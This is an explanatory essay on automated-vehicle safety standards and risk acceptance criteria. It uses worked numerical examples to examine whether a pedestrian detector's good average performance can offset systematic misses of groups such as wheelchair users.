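ISO 21448 sets two conditions. The remaining risk of a hazardous event must be below the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 might meet the first condition but fail the second if the people it misses are always crouching adults. The standard does not define when the risk to a particular group becomes unreasonable, and its clauses on hazards, their causes and the testing strategy do not require a numerical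 estimate of risk.

Developers cannot stage a scenario they have not thought of, so for unknown hazardous scenarios the standard requires evidence, with "sufficient confidence", that their combined risk meets the acceptance criteria. Developers can vary the details of simulated scenes, randomly or systematically, and drive test cars through ordinary traffic. If the cars rarely behave dangerously in a representative sample of traffic, the unknown scenarios together cannot be causing dangerous behaviour often. The validation target is the amount of driving needed to show this, and it is very large for rare deaths.

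Exploration can also find individual scenarios. When a test car fails to brake for a crouching adult, the scenario moves from unknown to known, and the developers can start to fix the failure. But a random search finds common problems first, so the scenarios it misses tend to be rare.

### Choosing an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion defines the level at which risk is no longer unreasonable. *Risk Management Core* points out that ISO 26262 gives neither the criteria behind the ASILs nor how much each ASIL must reduce risk. ISO 21448 requires developers to choose a criterion for each hazard and write it down.

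The criterion can be a number, such as at most one accident in a given distance, or a comparison. For a lane-keeping system that sometimes nudges the steering wheel needlessly, ISO suggests comparing the nudge with a gust of side wind. Drivers already cope with gusts, so a nudge no stronger than a gust may be acceptable.

For larger risks, the usual starting point is human driving. Under the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. A similar principle, positive risk balance, requires less harm overall than human drivers cause. Developers can take the human accident rate from traffic statistics, but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that data from human driving may not describe the situations automated vehicles get into. For example, a cautious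 automated car may have fewer fast collisions but be hit from behind more often.

Minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. A new technology must not raise that rate noticeably. The railway standard EN 50126, which ISO lists in the bibliography of ISO 21448, has used a rate of two deaths per 10,000 people a year and allowed any one technical system a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. For somebody who spends 300 hours a year in a driverless car, the limit is one death in 30 million hours.

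The third approach is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Developers keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would far exceed the benefit. This gives developers a reason to keep improving a system even after it is as safe as a human driver, but it does not by itself set a numerical target for risk. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* notes that developers still have to determine what level of risk to expect, and leaves estimating the risk from functional insufficiencies to future research.

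These approaches can give very different limits for the same car, and ISO 21448 does not rank them. The choice also affects who is protected. Comparison with human driving is based on total deaths, so fewer deaths among passengers can offset more deaths among pedestrians. Minimum endogenous mortality limits the risk to an individual, which leaves less room for this trade-off, provided that developers calculate it for the people most at risk.

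### Dividing the limit among hazards

Engineers who work on one hazard need a more specific criterion than one for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's approach, which gives each hazard a provisional budget as a fraction of the total acceptable risk. If a hazard exceeds its budget, engineers can add safety measures or change the product so that the dangerous scenario becomes rarer or less severe. Changing the product usually has the largest effect. For example, limiting a car to 30 km/h on streets with many pedestrians greatly shortens its stopping distance, however good its detector is.

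The next step is to work out how often the car may behave dangerously. An annex to ISO 21448 gives a formula for this:

permitted rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance that somebody is in danger × chance that nobody prevents the accident × chance that it causes the harm in question

Suppose the permitted rate of pedestrian deaths is one per 100 million hours, half of the people in danger fail to get out of the way, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the detector stops working for a few seconds at random, and somebody is in the car's path during 1% of these failures, the permitted failure rate is one per 50,000 hours. But if the detector fails only on crouching adults in the road, somebody is in the car's path every time it fails. The permitted failure rate is then 100 times lower, at one per 5 million hours.

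*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* finds two further problems with the formula. The formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several may cause the same harm and their rates have to be added. It also treats probabilities taken from field data as if they did not depend on the car. In the paper's example, a sheet of ice falls from a truck onto the automated car behind it. How often the car is behind a truck depends partly on whether its route planner prefers highways.

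Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, take the same objection further by arguing that an automated car's driving decisions determine many of the situations it gets into, so engineers cannot treat exposure as given. A car programmed to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s², for passenger comfort, will keep its distance and rarely need to brake harder than 4 m/s². They propose to start with the consequences of accidents. A quantitative risk norm sorts these into classes by severity, from frightening someone to killing them, and sets a maximum frequency for each class.

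Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types, with each incident belonging to exactly one. For each type, they estimate what share of incidents leads to each consequence. In one of Warg and colleagues' illustrations, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. In each consequence class, the frequencies from all the types must add up to less than the limit. Each type becomes a safety goal, such as a maximum frequency for collisions below 10 km/h.

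The following table uses that 70/30 split, with invented numbers for everything else. All figures are events per million hours of driving.

| | Light injury | Moderate injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for the class | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| From 4 slow collisions | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| From 0.8 faster collisions | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Total | 3.04 | 1.68 | 0.08 |

This car meets the risk norm. Suppose a software update prevents every slow collision but increases the faster ones from 0.8 to 1.5 per million hours. Total collisions fall by more than two thirds, from 4.8 to 1.5, which would be a great improvement if the only limit were on total collisions. But the car now fails the risk norm, because deaths rise to 0.15, above the limit of 0.1. The unused allowance for light injuries cannot offset the excess deaths.

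Averaging is still possible within a class. All the permitted deaths could fall on one group, and Warg and colleagues say this would hardly be acceptable if the group were children, even if the total were low. Engineers can prevent this by giving collisions with children their own type and limit. They could do the same for crouching adults once somebody has identified the problem. This would not work for every group, because engineers must be able to turn a type into requirements. Warg and colleagues give the example of pedestrians with haemophilia, whom no camera can tell apart from other pedestrians.

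A risk norm also makes a detector's misses comparable to hardware failures. Both count towards the same limits on injuries, as do software bugs, because the norm applies whatever the cause. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that openly stating a permitted number of deaths may be controversial, but reply that current standards also accept some deaths implicitly. They leave the actual limits to society.

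To apply the norm to a detector, engineers need a limit per encounter. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) obtains one by dividing the average time between pedestrians by the shortest acceptable average time between accidents. Each car in the fleet with the faulty detector meets about 24 pedestrians in its path per hour. With a limit of one death in 10 million hours, at most one encounter in 240 million may be fatal. If one miss in ten kills somebody, the detector may miss one pedestrian in 24 million. It misses one in 100,000, which is 240 times the limit.

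The number of pedestrians varies from street to street, so a limit based on the average may be wrong for the street the car is on. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues propose that the vehicle assess while driving whether it is meeting the norm, taking account of its own capabilities and the conditions around it.

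### A dangerous component with no ASIL

Developers sometimes conclude that a component rated QM, the rating below ASIL A, cannot be dangerous. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm test that conclusion on a perception component in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a feature that steers the car on motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The feature is available only when a learned perception component detects that the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the car is on a road that runs close to a motorway and resembles one. The component wrongly identifies this road as the motorway, so the feature becomes available, and the driver turns it on. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle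 or an object.

They first analysed this event under ISO 26262 and rated it S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM. Their written justification was that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe. The event therefore got no safety goal that the component had to meet. One class higher on any of the three scales would have given ASIL A.

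They then analysed the same event under ISO 21448 and again rated it S2 and C2. Both ratings are above zero, so the standard requires an assessment of the remaining risk. They used a tree of possible causes to trace the event to a learning problem in the perception component. To continue the example, they assumed that the risk exceeded the acceptance criterion and wrote a requirement that the car use several different kinds of sensing to confirm that it is on a suitable road.

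From this they used ISO/PAS 8800 to derive more detailed requirements for the learned component, none of which would have followed from the QM rating. The component must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must start alerting the driver and slowing down in a controlled way within 100 milliseconds.

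The example is good evidence that a QM rating doesn't show a learned component to be safe. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the same event with the same severity and controllability under both standards, and only ISO 21448 led to further work. The example is much weaker evidence about how dangerous such components are, because they assumed the risk was excessive and did not measure it. They present the requirements as a proof of concept and report no test of them.

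The numbers also don't obviously fit together. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an acceptance target. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, so at most one in every 1,000 false classifications could lead to an undesired event. Some would be harmless, such as wrongly refusing to offer the feature on a real motorway, but the driver or other parts of the car would have to keep the rest within that limit. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves argue that a driver who trusts the car's offer is not a reliable check on it.

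They recommend a full ISO 21448 analysis of every AI perception component, whatever its ISO 26262 rating. This would cost developers more, but without it, whether anyone examines a component at all would depend on an assumption about the driver.

### How much unknown hazard remains

The main objection to ISO 21448 is that nobody can know how many hazardous scenarios are still undiscovered. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard expects trial and error during development, but presumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before they put the vehicle on the road. New situations keep arising on public roads, however. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* treats the question of when developers can stop searching for scenarios as open.

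The standard requires developers to show that the unknown scenarios together carry an acceptable risk, not to find every one. A representative sample of driving can in principle show this without identifying any of them. Whether the objection holds then depends on how representative the sample is. Test cars that drive mostly on dry days in one city give little information about snow or about another city.

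The standard also assumes that some hazards will be discovered only after release. Before selling the car, the developer has to set up a process for monitoring it in traffic, and has to evaluate the risk again if a new triggering condition is discovered. A recorder in the car can save data from moments when an emergency system reacted, a driver unexpectedly took over or the car brought itself to a stop. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, also want to use data from customers' cars to estimate how often each driving scenario occurs. They can already convert a recorded drive into a sequence of manoeuvres with speeds and distances, but how best to represent the probabilities is still an open research question.

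Monitoring works best for errors that a person or system in the car notices. If a driver brakes for a crouching adult whom the network has missed, the recorder can save the event and the developer can learn from it. If a driverless car misses the same person and passes half a metre away, it does not brake or swerve, so nothing triggers the recorder, and the network's data show an empty road. The developer may learn of the problem only when one of the cars hits somebody.

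## Why good average performance does not offset a rare catastrophic failure

ISO's safety standards leave a developer little room to argue that the injuries a driverless car prevents make up for its failure to detect some people. This applies even if a car that cannot recognise crouching adults injures fewer people overall than the human drivers it replaces. The standards do use averages that permit some harm. A limit of 10 hardware failures per billion hours is an average over many cars and many hours, and so is an acceptance criterion of one death in 10 million hours. But good results on one hazard, such as leaving the lane, cannot offset an unreasonable risk from another, such as failing to brake.

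Under ISO 26262, good average performance does not offset a rare catastrophic failure, because each hazardous event is rated separately for severity, exposure and controllability, and good performance elsewhere does not improve any of these ratings. ISO 21448 comes closer to stating this explicitly, by requiring that no known scenario lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

UL 4600, by contrast, defines acceptable risk by the overall risk of the vehicle and lets the developer define "safe" in the safety case, as Koopman and Widen summarise it. On that definition alone, a low total could make up for one bad hazard, unless the safety case also limits hazards individually. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that European approval rules for automated vehicles also refer to the total. UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation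 2022/1426 both define unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than with a competent and careful human driver. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but the comparison is still of overall risk.

### A detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians

A pedestrian detector's recall is the share of pedestrians present that it finds. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and a detector misses every wheelchair user but finds everyone else. Its recall is 99.9%. The table compares it with two detectors that miss people at random, over a day in which the fleet meets 200,000 pedestrians.

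| Detector | Recall, all pedestrians | Recall, wheelchair users | People missed | Wheelchair users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only wheelchair users | 99.9% | 0% | 200 | 200 |
| Misses 1 in 1,000 at random | 99.9% | 99.9% | 200 | 0.2 |
| Misses 1 in 500 at random | 99.8% | 99.8% | 400 | 0.4 |

Suppose one detector misses every wheelchair user but nobody else, and another misses 1 in 500 people, whether or not they use a wheelchair. If fewer than 1 in 500 people use wheelchairs, the first detector has higher overall recall, and a developer who chooses by that measure will prefer it. Yet it will miss a wheelchair user who crosses in front of these cars twice a day every time, while the second detector will miss that person about once every eight months.

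### What training on an average does

Such a blind spot can easily arise from the way developers train networks. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give the standard formula for the quantity that training tries to make small:

average loss = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here m is the number of training examples, x is an image, y is the correct answer for that image, and h(x) is the network's answer. The loss L measures how far the two answers differ. Machine-learning researchers call the result "empirical risk", but it measures error, not the chance of an injury.

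If 1 training example in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user and the rest show other pedestrians, the average splits into two parts:

average loss = 0.999 × (loss on other pedestrians) + 0.001 × (loss on wheelchair users)

L is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If the network gives each wheelchair user only a 1% chance of being a person, the loss on them is 4.6. Reducing it to zero would lower the average loss by 0.0046. If the loss on other pedestrians is 0.05, a 10% improvement there would lower the average by 0.0050. The average loss therefore falls slightly more when the network becomes a little surer about people it already detects than when it learns to detect wheelchair users.

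A large enough network may learn to handle both the common case and the rare one, because training on the wheelchair images still improves how it handles them. When improving one case worsens the other, training usually favors the common case. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this as a general tendency of statistical learning, which reaches a low overall error rate by trading away performance on rare cases.

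If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the second part of the sum disappears. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the network's behaviour in such gaps depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the learning method. The network trained on almost no images of crouching adults is in nearly the same position, even though its training loss could be almost zero.

The usual loss also does not weight errors by their consequences. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note that it does not distinguish mistaking a person for road from less dangerous errors, such as mistaking a bus for a truck. In their comparison with safety engineering, the training data account for exposure because common situations appear more often, but developers have to add severity themselves.

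Developers can make rare failures count for more in training by weighting the examples. If each wheelchair image counts 100 times, correcting the missed wheelchair users is worth about 90 times as much as the 10% improvement on other pedestrians. The National Academies recommend going further and dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, each with its own accuracy target and enough training data to reach it. Both remedies help wheelchair users only if someone has thought to include them. Abrecht and colleagues also warn that extra data for one group can affect performance on others.

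Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest limiting the risk to a protected group to at most 5/4 of the risk to everybody else. Their formula needs a correction for small groups, because it adds up the harm to each group without dividing by the group's size. A detector that missed every wheelchair user and 1% of other pedestrians would have a ratio of about 0.1 and pass. Dividing by group size raises the ratio to 100, so the detector fails. They evidently intended this division, since they describe the limit as applying to the risk to members of the group.

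### The argument against averaging

The case against accepting a good average in place of a repair rests on five premises:

1. People accept the risk from a vehicle one hazard at a time.
2. A benefit to one group does not make up for harm to another.
3. A learned component's errors are systematic, and every car in the fleet repeats them.
4. The data behind an average contain few rare cases.
5. It is unreasonable to leave a known defect in place if somebody can repair it.

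An average can hide a fatal failure because of systematic errors and a shortage of rare cases. The premises about hazards, groups and repair determine whether a developer can use a good average to excuse a known failure.

Judging hazards one at a time fits how NHTSA, the American regulator, works. It looks for a specific defect that it can connect with a pattern of losses, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically considered a vehicle's net effect on safety. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, reasoned similarly that a death from an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, even though airbags save many lives. The manufacturer escapes liability only if it has done everything people could reasonably expect of it to minimise the risk.

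However, engineers have some freedom in how broadly they define a hazard. "Failing to brake for a pedestrian" covers wheelchair users and all other pedestrians, so a developer can average the misses across them within that one hazard. Rating hazards separately therefore leaves a serious gap, because it stops a developer from offsetting missed pedestrians with good steering but not from offsetting missed wheelchair users with good detection of people on foot. Protecting wheelchair users requires a rule about groups, such as ISO 21448's condition on specific road users.

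Risk transfer moves risk onto people who bore less of it before, and it can happen even when total risk falls. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, list it among the problems that a simple comparison with human drivers leaves out. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, they imagine that automation halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If pedestrians had accounted for 20 of every 100 road deaths, those 100 deaths would become 50, including 40 pedestrians. Other road users would have 70 fewer deaths, while more pedestrians would die without having had any say in whether people bought the cars.

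Koopman and Widen also give a real example that may involve risk transfer. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This shows that a poor neighbourhood can bear a large share of the trouble from a technology under test. The figure does not show that the cars drove worse there, since fire crews answer unusually many calls in the district.

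A defender of averages can reply that almost every safety measure harms somebody. The German commission concluded that programming a car to reduce the number of victims in an unavoidable accident could be justified if this lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, makes the same point in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM. He contrasts such programming with shooting down a hijacked plane, whose passengers can be identified in advance.

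The commission's reasoning also applies to detectors, although the commission was not discussing them. By that reasoning, a detector that misses people at random could be excusable, but one that systematically misses wheelchair users could not, because anyone who knows about the failure also knows who is in danger.

A literal requirement to reduce risk equally for everybody is too strict, though. Suppose human drivers fail to brake for 1 pedestrian in 1,000, whether or not the person uses a wheelchair, while an automated car fails to brake for 1 wheelchair user in 2,000 and 1 other pedestrian in 10,000. Wheelchair users benefit less than others, which may be unfair, but the car has still halved their risk, so it has not shifted any risk onto them.

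Systematic errors can lead to many more collisions than random errors, even when average recall is the same. In the table, the detector misses 200 people a day whether it misses wheelchair users or misses 1 person in 1,000 at random. However, the car can usually recover from a random miss within the next few camera images, but not from a systematic one.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives another reason to distrust averages: they mean little when a system makes few predictions. If doctors use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, its worst error matters more than its average error. This argument is weak for a fleet that meets 200,000 pedestrians a day, because that many cases produce a stable average. It is stronger for one wheelchair user who meets the cars ten times a week, and for rare combinations such as a wheelchair user in heavy snow.

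A random test sample may include none of the rare cases in which a detector fails. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen pedestrians has a 37% chance of including no wheelchair users, and a detector that misses only wheelchair users would then score 100%. If crouching adults are 1 pedestrian in 100,000, even a test on 10,000 pedestrians has a 90% chance of including none.

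Developers can add more images of wheelchair users to the test, but this complicates the result. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that a test score predicts performance on the road only if the training images, test images and road scenes are all independent samples from the same distribution. A test with extra rare cases no longer meets that condition. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting a separate figure for wheelchair users. It is harder to decide which other groups need one, because the network responds to pixels and not to what a picture means to a person. Few engineers would think of yellow clothing as a rare and dangerous case, but Koopman and Widen suggest that a network trained on too few images of people wearing it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

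Averages can also make a detector look worse than it is. In an example from Willers and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 km/h misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. This miss will almost certainly harm nobody, but common metrics count it the same as missing somebody directly in front of the car. A developer has good reason to exclude such misses, but doing so may raise the score considerably without making the car any safer for wheelchair users.

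The last premise, about repair, has support in the German commission's rules, which require manufacturers to keep observing the systems they have delivered and to improve them where this is technologically possible and reasonable. A duty to repair known defects could reward developers for not looking for them, but a duty to observe reduces that incentive, as does the search for unknown scenarios that ISO 21448 requires. Retraining can also introduce new errors, so the developer has to check the rest of the detector's performance before releasing the repair. This justifies some delay, but a good average does not justify leaving wheelchair users undetected indefinitely.

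### The case for judging the total

Those who hold the opposing view point to the people human drivers kill. The German commission made a positive risk balance, meaning less harm than human drivers cause, a condition for licensing automated vehicles. It added that if the balance is fundamentally positive, technologically unavoidable risks do not count against introducing the vehicles, and that introducing them may be ethically required if they can prevent harm. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis and publishes statistics comparing its crashes with those of human drivers, has made positive risk balance its main public criterion.

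*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by the American research organisation RAND, summarises *The Enemy of Good*, a study by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They estimated how many lives would be lost by delaying the introduction of autonomous vehicles. They modelled 500 possible futures, varying factors such as how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Introducing the cars earlier saved more lives in the near term in most of these futures, and in the long term in all of them.

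In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are almost perfect. People adopt these cars faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

The difference is 520,000 lives, or an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. At that rate, a six-month industry-wide pause to repair a blind spot would lead to 13,000 more deaths over the following decades. A pause by a developer with 1% of the cars would lead to about 130. Pausing would increase total deaths unless the blind spot would kill more people in those six months than the pause would over the following decades. The people who would die because of the pause are as real as the wheelchair users, even though nobody can name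 them or say which group they belong to.

This is a powerful argument against waiting for perfection, but it is weaker as a reason to leave one defect unrepaired. Kalra and Groves compared an early release with a delay of 20 years. They did not model a developer that repairs a detector while its cars continue to drive at lower speeds or with a human supervisor. Their early cars also improve because they gain experience on the road, and experience corrects a blind spot only if somebody notices the misses. Kalra herself thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. A public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. (Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, but RAND states that he had no influence on the study.)

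The German commission made a positive balance of risks a condition for licensing, but its rules support averaging less than that condition suggests. The rule that sets the condition also puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations. And the commission excused only technologically unavoidable risks, whereas a blind spot that better training images would remove is avoidable.

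Developers also have to decide what to compare the cars with. Koopman and Widen point out that mass transit is much safer than human driving. If robotaxis are as safe as human-driven cars but attract passengers from buses and trains, total transport deaths could rise. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* notes that a faulty software update can reverse even a real safety improvement, and treats avoiding a net increase in harm as the minimum for public acceptance. Developers must also avoid "risk hot spots", where harm is concentrated.

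### When small risks add up

Conversely, checking each hazard separately can miss a total risk that is too high. Suppose a driverless car is allowed to cause at most one death in 10 million hours, and its developer finds 200 hazards, each of which causes one death in a billion hours. Each hazard uses a hundredth of the limit, so an assessor who looks at them one by one may accept them all. But together they cause one death in 5 million hours, which is twice the limit.

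In *Risk Assessment*, Clemens says that listing hazards line by line often leads people to overlook their combined risk. This mistake is especially likely with driverless cars. Koopman and Widen warn that the hazards of these cars may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with many hazards that each occur very rarely. A developer could correctly judge almost every one of these hazards negligible on its own and still release a car that is dangerous because of their combined risk.

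UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks from different hazards. A developer can add the expected numbers of deaths even if the hazards share a cause, as long as it counts each death only once. It is harder to include hazards that nobody has found yet.

However, the total number of expected deaths does not show who is at risk. If the blind spot for wheelchair users accounts for 3% of that total, the developer could leave it unfixed and get under the limit by improving the car's behaviour at junctions. UL 4600's wider definition of a loss, which includes damage to property and the environment, doesn't solve this problem, because it adds more kinds of harm to the same total.

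### How aviation combines the two

Rules for large airliners derive the limit for each hazard from a total accident rate. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours, to failures of the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it. Dividing the rate for system failures equally among them limits each condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours, so that many small risks cannot easily add up to a large one.

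That limit is an average, and aviation engineers have long debated whether limiting the average is enough. Suppose a main pump fails once in a million hours, and on 1 flight in 1,000 its backup is already broken without anyone knowing. The chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit. But on a flight that takes off with a broken backup, the risk is one in a million per hour, a thousand times higher. Engineers call this the flight's specific risk. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted separate limits on how often such hidden failures may exist and on the risk to a flight that has one.

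The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. Applied to a driverless car, this ban would rule out relying on one network to detect pedestrians, even if the network missed only 1 person in a billion. Car standards have no equally general ban, partly because a second set of steering, braking and sensing equipment is a much larger share of the price of a car than of an airliner.

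### Whether a car has to pass both tests

A developer needs to limit both the total risk and the risk from each hazard. Without a limit on the total, 200 small hazards could each be acceptable but together exceed what is acceptable. Without a limit on each hazard, a car with an excellent overall record could pass even though it cannot detect wheelchair users. The developer also needs to check the risk to particular groups of people, because the average risk from a single hazard can hide a higher risk to one group.

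Koopman and Widen propose new definitions that would combine these requirements. A vehicle would be acceptable if its safety case showed that it met every safety constraint, meaning every limit that stakeholders place on its risk or on other aspects of the system. The constraints could include a positive risk balance and limits on net risk, individual risks and patterns of harm. Good performance on one constraint could not make up for failing another.

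Koopman and Widen propose redefining risk to combine the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with how important the consequences are to the people affected. Ten deaths of wheelchair users from one uncorrected defect could then count for more than ten unrelated deaths. Their proposal also includes constraints that are not directly connected with the number of injuries. For example, one carmaker recalled a system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen argue that such a system would probably still count as an unreasonable risk even if a study showed that it prevented rear-end collisions, because it automates breaking the law.

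Nolte and colleagues think part of this is unnecessary. They argue that existing definitions of risk already allow for more than physical harm, and that the new definition of loss mainly moves the complexity from one term to another. They would rather define harm as a violation of people's values, including mobility as well as physical wellbeing, and balance these values against each other. That would make it easier to justify a car that gives many people mobility at a small risk, but it would also bring back some of the offsetting that Koopman and Widen want to prevent.

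A developer can usually satisfy both the total and the individual limits by repairing the defect or restricting where and how fast the car drives. The limits conflict only when neither remedy is possible in a reasonable time. Suppose a fleet would reduce road deaths by 1,000 a year, but deaths of wheelchair users would rise from five to 20. Positive risk balance favours releasing the cars. ISO 21448's condition on specific road users would probably forbid it. Koopman and Widen's definitions would also forbid it if protecting wheelchair users were one of the constraints, but they do not specify who decides whether it is. Anyone who keeps the cars off the road must accept 1,000 more road deaths a year until somebody finds a repair.

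## From vehicle safety goals to requirements on learned perception

A safety goal such as "the car shall not fail to brake for a person in its path" applies to the whole car. Engineers cannot test a pedestrian-detection network against it directly, so they need requirements they can check on images: how far away the network must detect a person, how often it may miss one, and in what weather. ISO/PAS 8800 calls these AI safety requirements. Deriving them takes several steps, and at each step a limit on the danger to one person can turn into an average over many images.

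### How ISO/PAS 8800 derives a requirement

The vehicle-level analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 gives the AI system its initial safety requirements. The developer then defines the input space, meaning everything the system has to handle. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies this process to a network that detects stop signs, and divides the input space in two. The semantic part describes the road, including the signs, weather and light. The syntactic part describes the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. The developer starts with a rough version of both parts and refines them as tests reveal which features of the road affect the output.

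The later requirements protect only the people this definition covers. If a developer writes "upright pedestrians", a network can miss a crouching adult without violating any requirement, even though the car then violates its safety goal.

The next step is to trace possible errors to their causes. ISO provides a chain of cause and effect for this, which groups root causes into classes and classifies errors by their impact on safety. Each refined requirement must trace to a vehicle-level item, such as a safety requirement or a critical scenario, or to a root cause or triggering condition. For example, a requirement to collect more images of wheelchair users could trace to a shortage of such images in the training data.

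Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds two links to the chain from ISO 21448. The first link covers the causes of the insufficiency, such as gaps in the training data or limits of the network's structure. The second is a processing step after the network that may catch a wrong output, perhaps by comparing it with radar.

In Burton's account, later processing catches scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones. A missed object can also be harder to catch than a false alarm, because the network has reported nothing for the software to check. A developer may therefore accept more scattered false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

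The developer then limits how often the dangerous errors may occur, which requires a measure and a threshold. Burton writes the general condition as a fraction:

probability of inputs that satisfy both A and G ÷ probability of inputs that satisfy A ≥ AC

A stands for the assumptions, such as "a pedestrian is within 50 metres in daylight". G is the guarantee, such as "the network detects the pedestrian". AC is the acceptance criterion, here the smallest acceptable share of successes. Because this share is averaged over everyone the car meets, a network that misses every wheelchair user can still pass. If the developer adds a second condition in which A is "a wheelchair user is within 50 metres", the same network scores zero on that condition.

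The guarantee can also require more than good average performance. In Burton's pedestrian example, the network must detect each pedestrian within the critical range often enough and accurately enough to avoid a collision, in any sequence of N images. Burton leaves each project to set N and the rates, and accepts that nobody can know the true distribution of inputs, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

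For that reason Burton wants four kinds of evidence: direct measurements of the failure rate, tests of particular weaknesses, measures that catch errors while the car is driving, and measures during design, such as better training data. One kind will rarely be convincing alone. If a network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar check catches 99% of those misses, the two together miss 1 in 100,000. But the developer has to make that argument separately for each class of error, because the radar may catch a much smaller share of the misses in one class.

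Finally, the developer must report to the vehicle's engineers if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them in only part of the input space. The engineers might then make the car drive more slowly in fog. This works only for conditions the car can detect, such as the thickness of the fog, so it would not make the car slow down for a crouching adult the system has missed.

### The stop-sign example

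The British Standards Institution published Hawkins's example in January 2025. The example car has a camera, a network that draws labelled boxes around signs, and decision software that combines the network's results over time. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins doesn't specify the number. Dividing it by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass in that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one of them. The engineers also consider the distance the car needs to stop and how many detections the decision software needs before it acts.

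From this analysis Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

- The network shall detect stop signs on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the network shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The AI system shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The second requirement is ambiguously worded, but it probably means that the network must correctly report nothing in more than 99% of such frames. At 30 frames a second, that would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision software could not safely brake on a single detection.

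Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one figure for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is a common score for object detectors, on which 1 is perfect. The network has to reach it across four levels each of rain and fog, four glare settings, three levels of ambient light, and signs that are severely damaged or up to 50% hidden.

Those conditions make 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign. If the classes were equally represented, about 1,200 images would show stop signs, fewer than one per combination. The dataset also has too little heavy rain. Hawkins fills the gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare.

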